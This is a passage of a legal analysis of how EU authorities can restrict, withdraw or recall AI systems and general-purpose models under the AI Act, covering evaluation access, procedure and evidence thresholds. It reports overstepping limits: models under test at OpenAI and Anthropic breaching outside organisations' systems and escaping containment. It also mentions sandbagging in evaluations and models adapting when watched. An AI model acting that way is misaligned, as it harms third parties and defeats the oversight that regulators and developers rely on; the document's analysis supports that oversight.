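It is less certain whether the Office could use Article 16(3) alone, without preliminary findings or a non-compliance decision. Under the recitals, the Office may not use a general power to get around the limits on a more specific one. But the Office could cite the passage in the recitals that names Article 16(3) as a power the Omnibus did not limit in this way. A provider would answer that an order to end a breach requires a finding of breach, and that Article 75c sets the procedure for such findings. The provider seems to have the better argument, at least when the order rests on a breach.

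The AI Office may not be able to act against a system that is dangerous but breaks no rule, such as the earlier example of a health chatbot that recommends dangerous doses of medicine. A national authority can rely on Article 16(1) of the Market Surveillance Regulation, but Article 75a(1) of the AI Act gives the Office only the powers in Articles 14(4) and 16(3) of that regulation. The Office's exclusive competence also concerns "obligations under this Regulation", meaning the AI Act. The Office could argue that Article 16(3) only lists remedies for the problems described in Article 16(1), so the legislators must have meant it to have both. The recitals support this reading, since they give the Office all the powers that national authorities have under the two laws.

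### High-risk systems from December 2027

Once the high-risk requirements apply, the AI Office will also be able to order withdrawals in response to serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights law. Under Article 75(1a), providers in the Office's remit report these incidents to it instead of to national authorities. They must usually report within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within 10 days if someone has died.

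The Office then has seven days to take appropriate measures under Article 19 of the Market Surveillance Regulation. In the EU's consolidated text, that article requires the authority to have a product withdrawn or recalled if nothing else would eliminate a serious risk, and otherwise to ban its supply. The authority must assess how severe the hazard is and how likely it is to occur, and cannot call a risk serious merely because a safer product exists.

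The Office must pass incident reports to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. For an American developer with a representative in Dublin, that means the Irish authority, even if the incident happened in Poland. Article 75(1a) does not require the Office to inform the Polish authority.

The Office is also responsible for checking high-risk systems in its remit that need outside certification before sale, mainly biometric ones. It must delegate the checks to certification bodies, which act on the Commission's behalf. The Commission could therefore recall a system that a certifier had approved in its name.

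### Four systems sorted by authority

| System | Who can order it off the market | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's own chatbot, such as ChatGPT | AI Office | The same company makes the system and the model |
| An airline's rebooking assistant that runs on the GPT model | National authority | The airline provides the system but did not make the model |
| An assistant inside a very large social network, such as Grok on X | AI Office | The system is part of a designated platform |
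| A power grid's safety control system, built by a model developer on its own model | National authority | Critical infrastructure is an exception |

The AI Office would take over responsibility for the airline's assistant if the airline retrained the GPT model so heavily that it became the provider of a new model. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models suggest a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original, which an airline is unlikely to reach.

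Whether the AI Office can order power grid software off the market depends on what the software does and what happens if it fails. Under the Omnibus recitals, tools intended solely for optimisation or efficiency do not fulfil a safety function. If a model developer sells software intended only to reduce losses on power lines, the case may therefore go to the AI Office. But under Article 3(14), a component is also a safety component if its failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property", whatever its purpose. If a fault in the software could cut power to a hospital, the national authority would have a strong claim to the case.

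That authority could do little about the case in December 2026. The requirements for grid safety systems start a year later, and Article 16(1) of the Market Surveillance Regulation protects the health and safety of "users", who for grid software are arguably the control-room engineers rather than the hospital patients.

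## How can the Commission have a general-purpose model withdrawn?

Article 93(1)(c) of the Act lets the Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its supply, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But Articles 88 to 93 do not let the Commission ban the model, although a national authority can ban an AI system whose provider disobeys. The Commission's procedural rules provide for urgent interim measures, but industry disputes their legal basis.

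Few governments have even this much power over general-purpose models. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined forty AI laws, standards, international texts and company policies, mainly from the United States, Europe and Asia. Only seven contained a binding power or duty to stop AI, and Article 93(1)(c) was the only such provision that applied to general-purpose models.

### From suspicion to evaluation

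Article 88(1) makes the Commission the sole enforcer of Chapter V, which contains the duties of model providers. The Commission's help site gives the current text of the main enforcement articles: *Article 90* on alerts, *Article 91* on information, *Article 92* on evaluations, *Article 93* on measures and *Article 101* on fines.

The AI Office can look into a provider on its own initiative, because Article 89 allows it to monitor compliance. This includes checking whether providers follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that signatories can use to show they meet their duties. A company that builds a system on someone else's model can also complain to the Office. The airline with the rebooking assistant could do so if the model's developer withheld technical information it had to provide. Article 89 does not give the airline's passengers a right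 to complain.

Companies in the airline's position may be afraid to complain. When the Commission consulted on its procedural rules in spring 2026, Uuk (2026) warned in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* that a developer could retaliate by raising prices or cutting off access. Uuk was writing for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, and wanted the Commission to keep complainants' identities confidential. The final rules protect confidential information in general but do not mention complainants' identities.

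The scientific panel can prompt action with a qualified alert. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the panel's members, at least 31 of 60, to support an alert. The AI Office then has two weeks to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 or close the alert. If it asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start when the panel supplies it.

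The Commission usually then asks the provider for information, which can include the documentation the Act requires and anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn the provider about fines. The panel can ask the Commission to send such a request if a third of the panel's members agree.

In an evaluation, officials or outside experts examine the model itself. The AI Office can evaluate any general-purpose model to check compliance, but only if the information it has gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, without having to request information first.

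| Step | Article | Is it compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint or qualified alert | 89, 90 | No, the AI Office can act without either |
| Request for information | 91 | Only before an evaluation of compliance |
| Consultation of the Board | 92(1) | Yes, before any evaluation |
| Evaluation | 92 | Yes, before a request for mitigation measures; unclear before a request for withdrawal |
| Structured dialogue | 91(2), 92(7), 93(2) | No |
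| Commitments | 93(3) | No, but they can end the case |
| Request for measures | 93(1) | No, the Commission "may" make one |

The AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the provider before it requests information, before it requests access to the model, and before it requests measures. BSA (2026), a software trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted the dialogue to be compulsory before any request for access, because the provider's existing documents might already settle the matter. The Commission left it optional.

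### What evaluators can examine

Article 92(3) allows access through APIs, the interfaces that let other software use a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) says what those means can be. They include access to:

- the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves
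- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the system's state during interaction with the model, which evaluators may inspect and modify
- anything that the provider's own employees can use.

These rules came into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), eight days after the Commission's powers over models began. The Commission must state in a formal decision what access it wants and by when. It can also set a minimum connection speed, so that a provider cannot obstruct an evaluation by supplying a very slow connection.

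The Commission can get access to a general-purpose model more easily than a national authority can get the source code of a high-risk system. The authority can demand source code only as a last resort, but the Commission can evaluate a model for systemic risk without first trying other means.

Industry bodies tried hard to narrow the list. BSA wanted the Commission to remove access to weights from it, arguing that weights are a prime target for theft and that anyone who holds them can retrain the model for another purpose. It proposed controlled API access, joint testing or secure environments in the developer's custody. Uuk supported broad access, because testers who can only send prompts to a model may miss what it can do. Uuk cited METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, which described its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 as "not robust to sandbagging" (a model deliberately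 performing below its ability).

The Commission kept access to model weights in its rules, which do not specify whether officials may take a copy. Officials could therefore still examine the weights on the developer's machines, which would address much of BSA's concern about theft.

The changes between the March draft and the July text were mostly small. The draft, as quoted in PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026), let the Commission require a provider to "disable and remove" any logging of the Commission's access. The final version kept only "disable". CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for computer, communications and internet companies, had wanted the whole provision deleted, arguing that logs help protect a model against intruders and that the Act requires cybersecurity. The Commission justified the power by saying that a provider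 could otherwise watch the tests, and Uuk added that the provider might then adapt the model's behaviour to them.

BSA had also complained that nothing in the draft tied the extent of access to the purpose of the evaluation. The final text requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", a weaker condition than the "necessary and proportionate" test BSA wanted.

Uuk asked for access to versions of a model without its safeguards, because safeguards can block instructions for making a weapon that the model is still capable of producing. The final text does not mention such versions, but it requires providers to ensure that no "technical or other constraints" materially impede an appropriate evaluation. The AI Office could reasonably argue that a refusal filter is such a constraint.

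Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. BSA pointed out that such a model may therefore run on thousands of computers that its developer does not control, and wanted the rules to cover only infrastructure that the provider owns or controls. The Commission did not make that distinction. However, a developer could hardly give inspectors access to a stranger's server, and Article 101 allows a fine only for intentional or negligent conduct.

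#### Who carries out the evaluation

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. It can recruit them through an open call, choose them from a standing list, use the EU's procurement rules, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. CCIA Europe objected to the last option because the panel that warns about a model might then supply the experts who evaluate it. But Article 92(2) of the Act allows the Commission to use panel members, so the implementing regulation could hardly have ruled them out.

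The final rules on expert independence partly satisfy both sides. Experts must declare their interests, as Uuk had requested, and the Commission may dismiss an expert whose independence comes into serious doubt. Providers can submit reasoned concerns about an expert but cannot veto the appointment. When assessing independence, the Commission must consider any contracts with model providers over at least the previous 12 months. The final text omits Uuk's proposal that experts wait 12 months before taking a job with a provider, which was meant to stop them from writing lenient reports in the hope of being hired.

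### What Article 93 lets the Commission request

Article 93(1) lists three kinds of measure that the Commission may request "where necessary and appropriate":

- **Point (a):** measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54. Article 53 requires technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there.
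- **Point (b):** measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has led to "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level".
- **Point (c):** to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

#### The missing Article 55

Point (a) leaves out Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk, such as reducing risks and reporting serious incidents. So if a developer fails to report a serious incident, the Commission can fine it under Article 101(1)(a) for infringing the Act but, oddly, cannot use point (a) to request the report.

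The legislators may have thought that point (b) would cover everything in Article 55. It can address weak safeguards, though only after an evaluation, and is poorly suited to a failure to report, which breaks the rules but may not amount to a systemic risk.

According to a recital in Springlex's online copy of the Act, "compliance with the obligations should be enforceable" through requests for measures, with no exception for Article 55. The Commission could cite the recital to support a wider reading of point (a). But EU courts use recitals to interpret a provision, not to add words to it, and point (a) plainly refers to two articles. The Omnibus did not correct the omission of Article 55.

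#### Does point (c) stand alone?

Read literally, point (c) requires only that withdrawal be "necessary and appropriate". The legislators put a demanding condition in point (b) but did not repeat it in point (c), which suggests that they left it out deliberately. On this reading, the Commission can request a withdrawal without an evaluation.

A provider would answer that this reading attaches fewer conditions to the more severe measure. The Commission would need an evaluation and a serious concern before it could request a better filter, but neither before it could request withdrawal of the whole model. It could avoid the condition in point (b) by requesting withdrawal instead. On the provider's reading, withdrawal is a last resort, available only if the Commission has first established grounds for a request under point (a) or (b).

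That reading, too, has a serious weakness. Evaluators need the provider's cooperation to examine a model's internals. If the Commission could not act on a systemic risk without an evaluation, a provider that wanted to hide the risk could refuse access, accept a fine and keep its model on the market.

A third reading avoids both problems. A withdrawal must be necessary for some purpose, and Article 88(1) gives the Commission its powers so that it can enforce Chapter V. Point (c) would then require either a breach of that chapter, including Article 55, or a systemic risk, but not the specific procedure in point (b). Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, similarly describes the power as one for cases of "noncompliance or serious systemic risk", but does not discuss the other readings.

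This third reading is probably the best because it gives point (c) a purpose without adding a condition that the legislators left out. To have a model withdrawn, the Commission would still have to show that milder measures would not be enough, which would usually be difficult without an evaluation.

Which reading is correct matters most for models marketed before August 2025. Their providers' duties do not apply until August 2027, so the Commission can hardly accuse those providers of a breach before then. It could still request the withdrawal of such a model because of a systemic risk under the third reading, but would have to complete an evaluation first under the provider's reading.

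#### Models without systemic risk

Point (c) refers to "the model", while other parts of Articles 92 and 93 specify models "with systemic risk". The Commission can therefore request the withdrawal of any general-purpose model, at least on the wording.

For a model without systemic risk, the reason would have to be a breach of Article 53 or 54, such as a developer's persistent refusal to publish a summary of its training data. Article 83 also allows high-risk systems to be withdrawn for missing paperwork, though this may seem excessive. The Commission has even fewer grounds against open-source models in this group, because the Act exempts them from providing technical documentation and appointing a representative, leaving only the duties to have a copyright policy and publish the training summary.

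The Commission would normally try a fine first. A fine may not work against a small foreign developer with no assets in the EU, but a request for withdrawal would be no more effective, because the penalty for ignoring it is another fine.

Some models may be dangerous without breaking any rule or counting as a systemic risk. If such a model is capable enough, the Commission can designate it a model with systemic risk, and Article 55 and point (b) then apply to it.

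#### Commitments and voluntary withdrawal

A provider can sometimes avoid a request by offering commitments. Under Article 93(3), the Commission can make these commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies can settle a case by promising to change their behaviour.

The option is narrower than the one for AI systems. Only a provider of a model with systemic risk can use it, only during a structured dialogue, and only for measures that address a systemic risk. If the AI Office decides not to hold a dialogue, the provider has no formal opportunity to offer such measures.

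Providers that have signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice have also promised to act without being asked. As Perez notes, they have agreed to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if necessary when its systemic risks are not acceptable. But each company decides for itself what is acceptable. The Code is voluntary, so breaking this promise is not in itself a breach of the Act, though it could help the Commission prove a breach of Article 55.

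### Is a request an order?

A provider that refuses a request from the Commission risks a fine, because Article 101(1)(c) penalises a failure to comply with "a measure requested under Article 93". Perez therefore counts the power as binding, even though it is worded as a request.

The Commission's own rules suggest the same. The 2026 implementing regulation refers to "a decision requesting access" to a model, and the 2025 rules on the scientific panel refer to a decision to issue a request for information. In EU law, a decision binds the company it is addressed to. If the Commission makes those requests by decision, it would presumably request a withdrawal by decision too, rather than in an ordinary letter.

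The better view is that a request for measures under Article 93 creates a duty to comply. Otherwise, the Commission could punish companies under Article 101 for declining something they were free to decline. A provider could argue that the legislators chose a softer instrument for measures, perhaps to encourage negotiation. Articles 91 and 92 specify what a request must contain and provide that the provider "shall" supply what the Commission asks for, while Article 93 does neither. The request's exact legal form still matters, because it affects whether the provider can challenge the request in court.

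The real difference from an order against an AI system is what happens after a refusal:

| | National authority against a system | AI Office against a system | Commission against a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First demand | Order to correct, withdraw or recall | Order in a non-compliance decision | Request |
| If the provider refuses | Authority bans, withdraws or recalls the system | Office can prohibit or restrict supply | Fine |
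| Daily penalties | Depends on national law | Up to 5% of average daily turnover, on the likely reading | None |

No provision lets the Commission impose daily penalties on model providers or sets a maximum for them, even though Article 101 lists what the Commission must consider "in fixing the amount of the fine or periodic penalty payment". The implementing regulation also sets time limits for these penalties.

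Uuk noticed this gap in the draft and asked the Commission to fill it. The Commission did not, and probably could not have done so lawfully, because an implementing regulation can add detail to the Act but only the legislators can create a new penalty. In July 2026 they let the AI Office impose daily penalties for AI systems but not for models, which makes it harder to argue that Article 101 contains an implied power.

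The gap could harm the public while costing the provider little. A company with €10 billion in annual turnover faces a maximum fine of €300 million for refusing to withdraw a general-purpose model. By contrast, if it defied an order against an AI system for a year, daily penalties of about €1.4 million would add up to €500 million, on top of any fine. If a model earns more than the fine, a provider might decide to pay and keep the model on the market. The Commission could probably make a new request and fine the company again, but it would have to repeat the whole procedure.

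The AI Office's one alternative is to order the developer's own chatbot off the market, which it could do if the chatbot itself breached the Act. Other companies could still use the model in their own products.

### Opening and closing a case

The Commission can request information, evaluate a model and request its withdrawal without first opening formal proceedings, which under the implementing regulation concern fines. The regulation contains no procedure for requests under Article 93, because the Act authorised the Commission to write rules only for evaluations and fines. For example, the provider's right to at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings applies before a fine but not before a request to withdraw a model.

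The Commission can open proceedings on any of the four grounds in Article 101(1):

- The provider infringed the Act.
- It failed to comply with a request for information, or gave incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.
- It failed to carry out a measure requested under Article 93.
- It denied access for an evaluation.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of turnover on all four grounds, including withholding information or access, for which Christoph gives a maximum of 1%.

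The Commission has five years from an infringement, or from the end of a continuing one, to impose a fine. Each investigative step, even an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five-year period, but the total cannot exceed ten years plus any time the case spends in court. CCIA Europe wanted these steps to pause the period instead of restarting it, but the Commission did not accept this.

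If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings by a decision. If the proceedings began with a complaint from a company that builds on the model, the Commission must first let that company give its views. CCIA Europe wanted this requirement to be optional, while Uuk supported it because these companies bear much of the cost of an unsafe model.

A closed case can come back. The draft allowed the Commission to reopen one "at any time", which CCIA Europe said would leave providers in permanent uncertainty. The final text drops those words and gives examples of when the Commission may reopen a case:

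- Measures that it requested have not worked.
- The provider has broken its commitments.
- The closing decision relied on incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.
- The systemic risks of the model have changed significantly.

The list is not exhaustive, so the change may make little practical difference. The last example matters most for models that developers keep updating. If a developer released an update that made a cleared model much better at hacking, the Commission could reopen the case.

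## How has the Commission used its powers over models so far?

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had used only the mildest of these powers, which is to request information. It had not announced any evaluation of a model or any request to restrict, withdraw or recall one, but it was reportedly preparing formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic.

The cases concern incidents in the summer of 2026, when models under test at both companies reached outside organisations' systems. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market.

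### From the first briefings to talk of a recall

OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 30 July Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had entered three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to a news report that Euronext carried. An official said at the time that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally", which it had no power to do until 2 August.

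The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

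Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the Commission's questions to AI developers in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It sent separate questions about copyright to more than 30 companies, including developers that had not published the required summary of their training data.

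The requests were titled "Simple request for information". A request to a model provider under Article 91 is compulsory, unlike a simple request in a case about an AI system. Euractiv nevertheless reports that the Commission would send a second request before fining a company for not replying. The Commission seems to have chosen to start gently, since it could already impose a fine after the first request.

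More incidents came to light in September. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, and two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about it. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, would not say when the report had arrived. The date matters because Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known for weeks.

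On 11 September a journalist asked Regnier whether the Act gave the Commission any way to deal with such incidents. Regnier replied that the Commission could evaluate models and demand that providers reduce risks. In extreme cases, it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents, but Regnier was describing what Article 93 allows and did not threaten any particular model. The Commission also declined to say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU, and it can only withdraw a model that is on the EU market.

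### When did the questions about the incidents go out?

Some news reports date these requests to August and others to October. The Commission's own statements suggest that there were two rounds.

The August questions were about security practices in general, and OpenAI and Anthropic may not have been among the first recipients. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not written to every provider, because it was already in close dialogue with some. By mid-September, according to Cornelißen, the Commission had not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a formal request.

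Virkkunen first named OpenAI and Anthropic on 9 October, the date of dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), so both companies had received requests by then. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) adds that several Chinese firms had also received requests. Neither report gives the day the American companies received theirs.

On the same day, the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control, how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors), according to the European Commission. Virkkunen told the panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. One question was whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. In a speech in Dublin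 on 14 October, Virkkunen listed security, external evaluation and monitoring of use as topics of the requests, the same topics she had described in August.

The detailed questions about the incidents appear to have come later. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, the panel had contributed questions to the incident requests since its October meeting. The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about:

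- every instance in which a model had breached containment
- whether any of these incidents had affected the EU
- what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and their safety and security practices.

A press report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes these requests as additional. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

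The most likely sequence is therefore a general round that began on 24 August, followed by a round about the incidents after 9 October. One report partly conflicts with this sequence. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) already described an investigation into the hacking incidents. By Constantin's account of the report, the AI Office had sent its requests after finding the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. Perhaps the Office first sent a shorter request about the incidents and added the panel's questions later.

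### What formal cases would change

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. It also quotes a spokesperson's reply that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. So the Commission had not asked either company to withdraw a model.

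Opening proceedings would be a step towards a fine, but not necessarily towards a withdrawal, because the Commission can request a withdrawal without them. A Reuters interview in Dunya News, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), gives the maximum fine as 7% of turnover, but that is the limit for prohibited practices, and model providers face a maximum of 3%.

Timing could complicate a fine. By July, when both companies disclosed incidents, model providers already had duties under the Act, but the Commission could not yet fine them. EU law bars retroactive penalties, so a company could argue that the Commission cannot punish a breach that ended in July. The Commission would have to show that the failure continued into August, for example because the company had still not corrected its risk assessment. A withdrawal request would not raise this difficulty,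 because it addresses a present risk rather than punishing past conduct.

Uuk's newsletter describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, removal from the market and fines. They also want the EU to build its own capacity to check what companies tell it, because the strictest duties depend on the companies' declarations.

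The record so far partly supports the signatories, because the Commission has been asking companies to describe their own failures. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and is testing both, according to Cornelißen. But ENISA does not enforce the AI Act, so its tests are not in themselves an evaluation under Article 92.

### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

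Articles 2(8) and 3(63) support the view that the incidents fall outside the Commission's powers. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before the provider places it on the market. Article 3(63) leaves models used for research, development or prototyping before release out of the definition of a general-purpose model. On that wording, a model in a laboratory is not legally a general-purpose model, so the duties in Chapter V do not apply to it. Constantin and Stanciuc both report that lawyers raised the research exemption in October, because the incidents happened during tests.

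The other provision, Article 2(6), is less useful to the companies. It excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and a company testing a future product also has a commercial purpose. The Act's recitals deal with product-oriented research separately, in terms that match Article 2(8).

The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Commission might argue that a test stops being a laboratory test once the model has entered a third party's computers. This argument is weak because the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of an AI *system* for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. Nobody planned these intrusions, so they do not fit a definition that describes a planned trial.

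The better argument for coverage before release starts with Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks from the "development" of those models, as well as from their release and use. Legislators would have had little reason to include development if nothing before release counted. The recitals also call for measures throughout a model's lifecycle, and Virkkunen made the same point to Reuters on 9 October.

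Another recital says that the duties should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It makes an exception for models with systemic risk, which should always be subject to the relevant duties. This exception supports the Commission, but the recital also repeats that the definition does not cover models used solely for research before release, which supports the other side.

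Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the AI Act's scope because they keep it in-house. The question is relevant to OpenAI, which found in its technical report that an internal-only research model had "the broadest confirmed role" in the Hugging Face incident. Andrš considers the question especially important because companies increasingly use AI to do AI research, and much of that work happens before any release. If the Act exempted all of this work, a company could run its most capable models for months without any of the duties that apply to weaker models already on sale.

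#### The guidelines and the Code of Practice

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines for model providers define a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run, the initial stage in which the model learns from a large amount of data. Any further development by the same provider, before or after release, is part of the same model's lifecycle. The guidelines also count internal use of a model as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

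The safety chapter of the Code of Practice is more explicit. Its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, recognise that they should assess and reduce systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before and after release. They also promised to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The Code lists loss of control as one of those risks. Signatories must make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

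This makes it awkward for either company to argue that testing has nothing to do with its duties, but it does not settle the legal question. The guidelines do not bind courts and the Code is voluntary, so neither can narrow an exemption in Article 2 of the Act.

#### A way to reconcile the two sides

Article 2(8) exempts testing that takes place before *the model in question* reaches the market, so the exemption could end for each model on the day of its release. The provider's duties would then cover everything it does with the model, including internal tests of new versions. This reading gives some effect to the word "development" in Article 55 without making the exemption meaningless, and it is probably the best one.

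It would leave a gap, because companies would be covered when they test an updated version of a model that Europeans already use, but not when they test an entirely new and more capable one. The Commission may want to go further. Bloomberg's sources, as relayed by Stanciuc, say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. To make that case, the Commission would probably have to connect each incident to a model that the company had already placed on the EU market.

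### What could a withdrawal request reach?

The answer depends on which model was involved and whether its developer supplies it in Europe. The table relies on the interpretation above being correct.

| Model involved in an incident | Does the Act cover it? | What the Commission could request |
|---|---|---|
| New model that stays in the laboratory | Probably not | Nothing, because there is no supply to stop |
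| Unreleased model that the company uses internally to serve European customers | Yes, if courts accept the guidelines | An end to that use |
| Unreleased version of a model already on the EU market | Yes, if both come from the same pre-training run | Restriction or withdrawal of the released version, if it poses the same risk |
| New model released in the EU after the incident | Yes, from its release | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of that model |

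The three measures in Article 93(1)(c) concern a model's supply or its use by others, so the Commission cannot apply them to a model that its developer never makes available to others. None allows the Commission to order a developer in California to stop training a model, delete its weights or disconnect it from the internet.

Suppose a developer never sells its strongest model but uses it internally to decide which European customers' accounts to suspend. Under the guidelines' interpretation, the model is on the market because it affects those customers' rights. A restriction could stop the developer from using the model for these decisions, but would not necessarily stop it from using the model for research.

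If the incident involved an unreleased version of a model already on sale, the developer would point out that the released version may have had more safety training and may run behind filters that researchers switched off for the test. The Commission would need evidence that the released version is dangerous too.

The Commission would be in the strongest position if the provider later released the model. The research exemption no longer applies once a model is on the market, and the provider must then have a risk assessment that takes account of what happened in testing. The Commission could ask for access or, in a serious enough case, a withdrawal without waiting for a second incident.

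It is unclear whether the Commission could act just before a model's release. It may well know that the model is coming, because the duty to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk can arise before release. The Commission could also argue that to "restrict the making available" of a model includes setting limits in advance. But the Act does not require developers to get approval before a release, and a power to block one would come close to a licensing system that the legislators did not create. In the October interview reported by Inside IT, Virkkunen said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, but for now that is only advice to developers.

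Even if the Act does apply, withdrawing a chatbot from the EU would not make the company's next test safer. The fault in incidents like these may lie mainly in how the company contains its tests, so an order to improve containment would suit the problem better. The Commission's power to request measures against a systemic risk could cover such an order, but only after an evaluation.

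## How much evidence does an authority need?

An authority needs little evidence to start examining an AI system or model, but much more to take it off the market. To order the withdrawal of an AI system, it must usually establish a breach of the Act. To request the withdrawal of a model, the Commission can probably rely on a well-documented risk, even if scientists disagree about how large the risk is. Neither the authority nor the Commission has to wait until someone is harmed.

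### The thresholds compared

At almost every step, the Act uses a different phrase for the evidence an authority needs, and it neither defines nor ranks these phrases. The table starts with the phrases that apply when an authority looks into a case and ends with those that apply when it acts.

| Threshold | Article | Who applies it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sufficient reason to consider" that a system presents a risk | 79(2) | National authority | Evaluation of the system |
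| "Sufficient reason to consider" that a system is high-risk despite its provider's classification | 80(1) | National authority | Evaluation of the classification |
| "Well-founded and sufficient reasons to suspect" a breach | 75(2a) | National authority | Request that the AI Office assess a system |
| "Reasonable grounds to suspect non-compliance" | 75a(2) | AI Office | Formal investigation of a system |
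| "Reason to suspect" a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" | 90(1) | Scientific panel | Qualified alert about a model |
| "Prima facie finding of an infringement", plus urgency | 5(3) of the 2026 implementing regulation | Commission | Interim measures against a model |
| "Serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk | 93(1)(b) | Commission | Request to reduce the risk |
| "Necessary and appropriate" | 93(1) | Commission | Any request about a model, including withdrawal |
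| A finding that a system or its operator does not comply | 79(2), 75c(1) | National authority or AI Office | Order to correct, withdraw or recall a system |

The evidence required differs most clearly between suspecting a problem and finding one. "Sufficient reason" and "reasonable grounds" probably require much the same evidence, namely specific facts that would lead a sensible official to look further, such as a complaint with screenshots. In competition law, EU courts require sufficiently serious indications of a breach before the Commission inspects a company without warning, and they would probably expect something similar here.

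Some of the differences in wording may be accidental. Under Article 75a(2) in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, a national authority with "reason to suspect" a breach may ask the AI Office to assess a system. Article 75(2a) covers the same kind of request but requires "well-founded and sufficient reasons" and obliges the Office to reply within four months. The legislators may have chosen the stricter wording because the Office has to reply, or they may have kept two drafts of the same rule.

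The panel must identify a "concrete identifiable risk", but it needs only "reason to suspect" that the risk exists. A general warning that advanced AI could be dangerous would not qualify. A warning that a named model can write working attacks on power-grid software probably would, even if it relied on a handful of tests.

The Act's most demanding phrase about evidence of a model's risks is "serious and substantiated concern". "Substantiated" suggests evidence that other experts can check. But a concern is less than a finding, so the Commission does not have to prove that the harm will happen.

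The "necessary and appropriate" test applies to the remedy. A withdrawal is necessary only if milder measures would fail, so an authority needs more evidence to order a withdrawal than to require a small correction.

An authority has to prove any breach it finds. National law largely determines how strong the proof must be in national cases, so the standard may differ between member states. EU courts give companies the benefit of the doubt when the Commission fines them in competition cases, and would presumably do the same when it fines them under the AI Act.

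### When does a product present a risk?

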